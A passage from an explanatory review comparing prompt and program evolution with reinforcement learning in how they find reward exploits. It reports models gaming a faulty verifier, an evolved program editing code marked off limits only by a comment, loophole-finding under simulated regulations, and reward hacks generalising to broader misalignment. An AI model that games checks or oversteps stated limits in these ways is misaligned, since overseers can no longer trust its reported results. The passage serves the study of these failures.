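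However, people may not read a long prompt or program all the way through. A participant in the user study in *Promptimizer* (2025) called an automatically written prompt a "huge block of text" and found it hard to follow. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had programs of more than 1,000 lines, and mostly judged them by score charts and pictures of the results.

Prompts also stay readable only if the search method keeps them so. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that search for text to maximize the probability of a chosen answer consistently produce unintelligible strings. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) notes that these strings can still make a model behave in a specific way. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, presumably because a language model writes GEPA's prompts in ordinary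 English.

People can't always tell which of two prompts will work better, even when both are in ordinary English. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) cites cases in which prompts performed differently although people saw no obvious difference between them. Reading a prompt is a good way to find suspicious lines, but finding out what those lines do takes an experiment, as with the deep-research team's copied answers.

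### Few exploits or little search?

Thompson's circuit took 5,000 generations to evolve, and Woolley and Stanley allowed 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each, or 4.5 million pictures. The summarization experiment described at the start allowed thirty generations of ten prompts, or about 300 prompts. Some of the GEPA and SkillOpt searches compared 20 versions or fewer. If prompt searches have produced fewer recorded exploits than older systems, they may have tried too few candidates to find them.

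Suppose one rewrite in a thousand contains an exploit. The table shows the chance that a search will come across at least one.

| Rewrites tried | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,500 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A short search that finds no exploit is weak evidence that none exist. Even if one rewrite in ten contained an exploit, a search of 20 rewrites would find none about 12% of the time.

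A longer run by Poudel and colleagues shows how much the stopping point can matter. They allowed 1,500 rewrites. At rewrite 1,073, the best program was sound and scored 90.7. By rewrite 1,264, a program that kept the whole memory had replaced it, scoring 95.6. If they had stopped at 1,100, they would have had a good program and no exploit to report. The exploit changed code that was marked off limits only by a comment in the file, which the software didn't enforce.

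Counting rewrites can also make a prompt search look shorter than it is. If a language model needs thousands of attempts where an older system needed millions, 300 rewrites may explore as much as far more random mutations would. This applies best to exploits that a model can write in one step, such as the redefined list. Exploits that build up gradually, as Sims's towers did, need many rounds of selection, so short runs are probably most misleading about these exploits.

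Training experiments also suggest that more search finds more loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to score well under simulated regulations, and added a new rule each time a model found a loophole. They extended five runs from 10 rounds to 100. Most runs reached their highest scores early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. This was partly because the new rules closed the old loopholes but often left the underlying weakness in place.

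### What remains after the prompt is gone

If an instruction prompt contains an exploit, its owner can delete the prompt, and the model's weights will be unchanged. But a flawed training problem has already changed the weights by the time anyone notices the flaw.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The researchers trained a model using a verifier (a program that decides whether an answer is correct) that was faulty. Each training run used only 320 responses. The table gives average results on test problems over five runs.

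| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Answers that were correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |

The model already had a strong tendency to exploit the verifier, since more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Training made that tendency almost universal. Repairing the verifier afterwards would prevent further damage but wouldn't restore the lost accuracy. The developers could return to a saved copy of the model, but they would lose any useful training done since.

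The effects may also spread to other tasks. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of exploits in low-stakes tasks. The models then used new exploits and sometimes misbehaved in unrelated ways. All of those examples were chosen to show exploits, so a few faulty problems in a large training set would presumably have a weaker effect. In DéjàQ's archives, however, over a third of the problems were invalid after training.

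The difference disappears when a model trains on responses generated with an evolved prompt, as in Tiwari and colleagues' method. Deleting the prompt then does not undo whatever effect it had on the weights.

### Evolving weights instead of words

One experiment seems to suggest that evolution is less prone to exploits than reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution to change a language model's weights directly. In each round, their program makes 30 versions of the model by adding small random changes to all its weights, and scores each version. It then combines the changes, counting those that scored well more heavily, and applies the result to the model.

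They used this method and reinforcement learning to make a model with 7 billion weights answer more concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolved models never produced such strings, even though they had no penalty and their rewards were at least as high. The team ran each setting four times.

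Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons, though they say they still need direct evidence for them. First, reinforcement learning picks each token partly at random, so it can find by chance a single symbol that earns a high reward. Second, their form of evolution favours weights that still score well when changed slightly. Suppose one set of weights produces nonsense and scores 10, but slightly different weights score 2 on average. Another set gives proper short answers and scores 8, and slightly different weights average 7. Evolution of this kind would tend to move towards the second set.

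The result comes from one model and one simple reward, and the explanation doesn't fit prompts well. GEPA returns the single prompt with the best average score, so it can return an exploit even if every slight rewording of it fails. GEPA also makes large, informed changes to prompts, unlike the small, random changes made to the weights.

In a closer comparison for text, Liu and colleagues tested how many known loopholes in simulated regulations different methods could find with the same number of attempts. EvoPrompt bred a population of texts, while the simplest method sampled repeatedly from the unchanged model. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

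| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| EvoPrompt | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Reinforcement learning found more loopholes in the real regulations, EvoPrompt found more in the fictional worlds, and the two tied on the invented regulations. These results give no evidence that evolving text is generally safer. In two of the three sets, EvoPrompt did no better than repeated sampling, so the model could probably have written many of these exploits without any selection.
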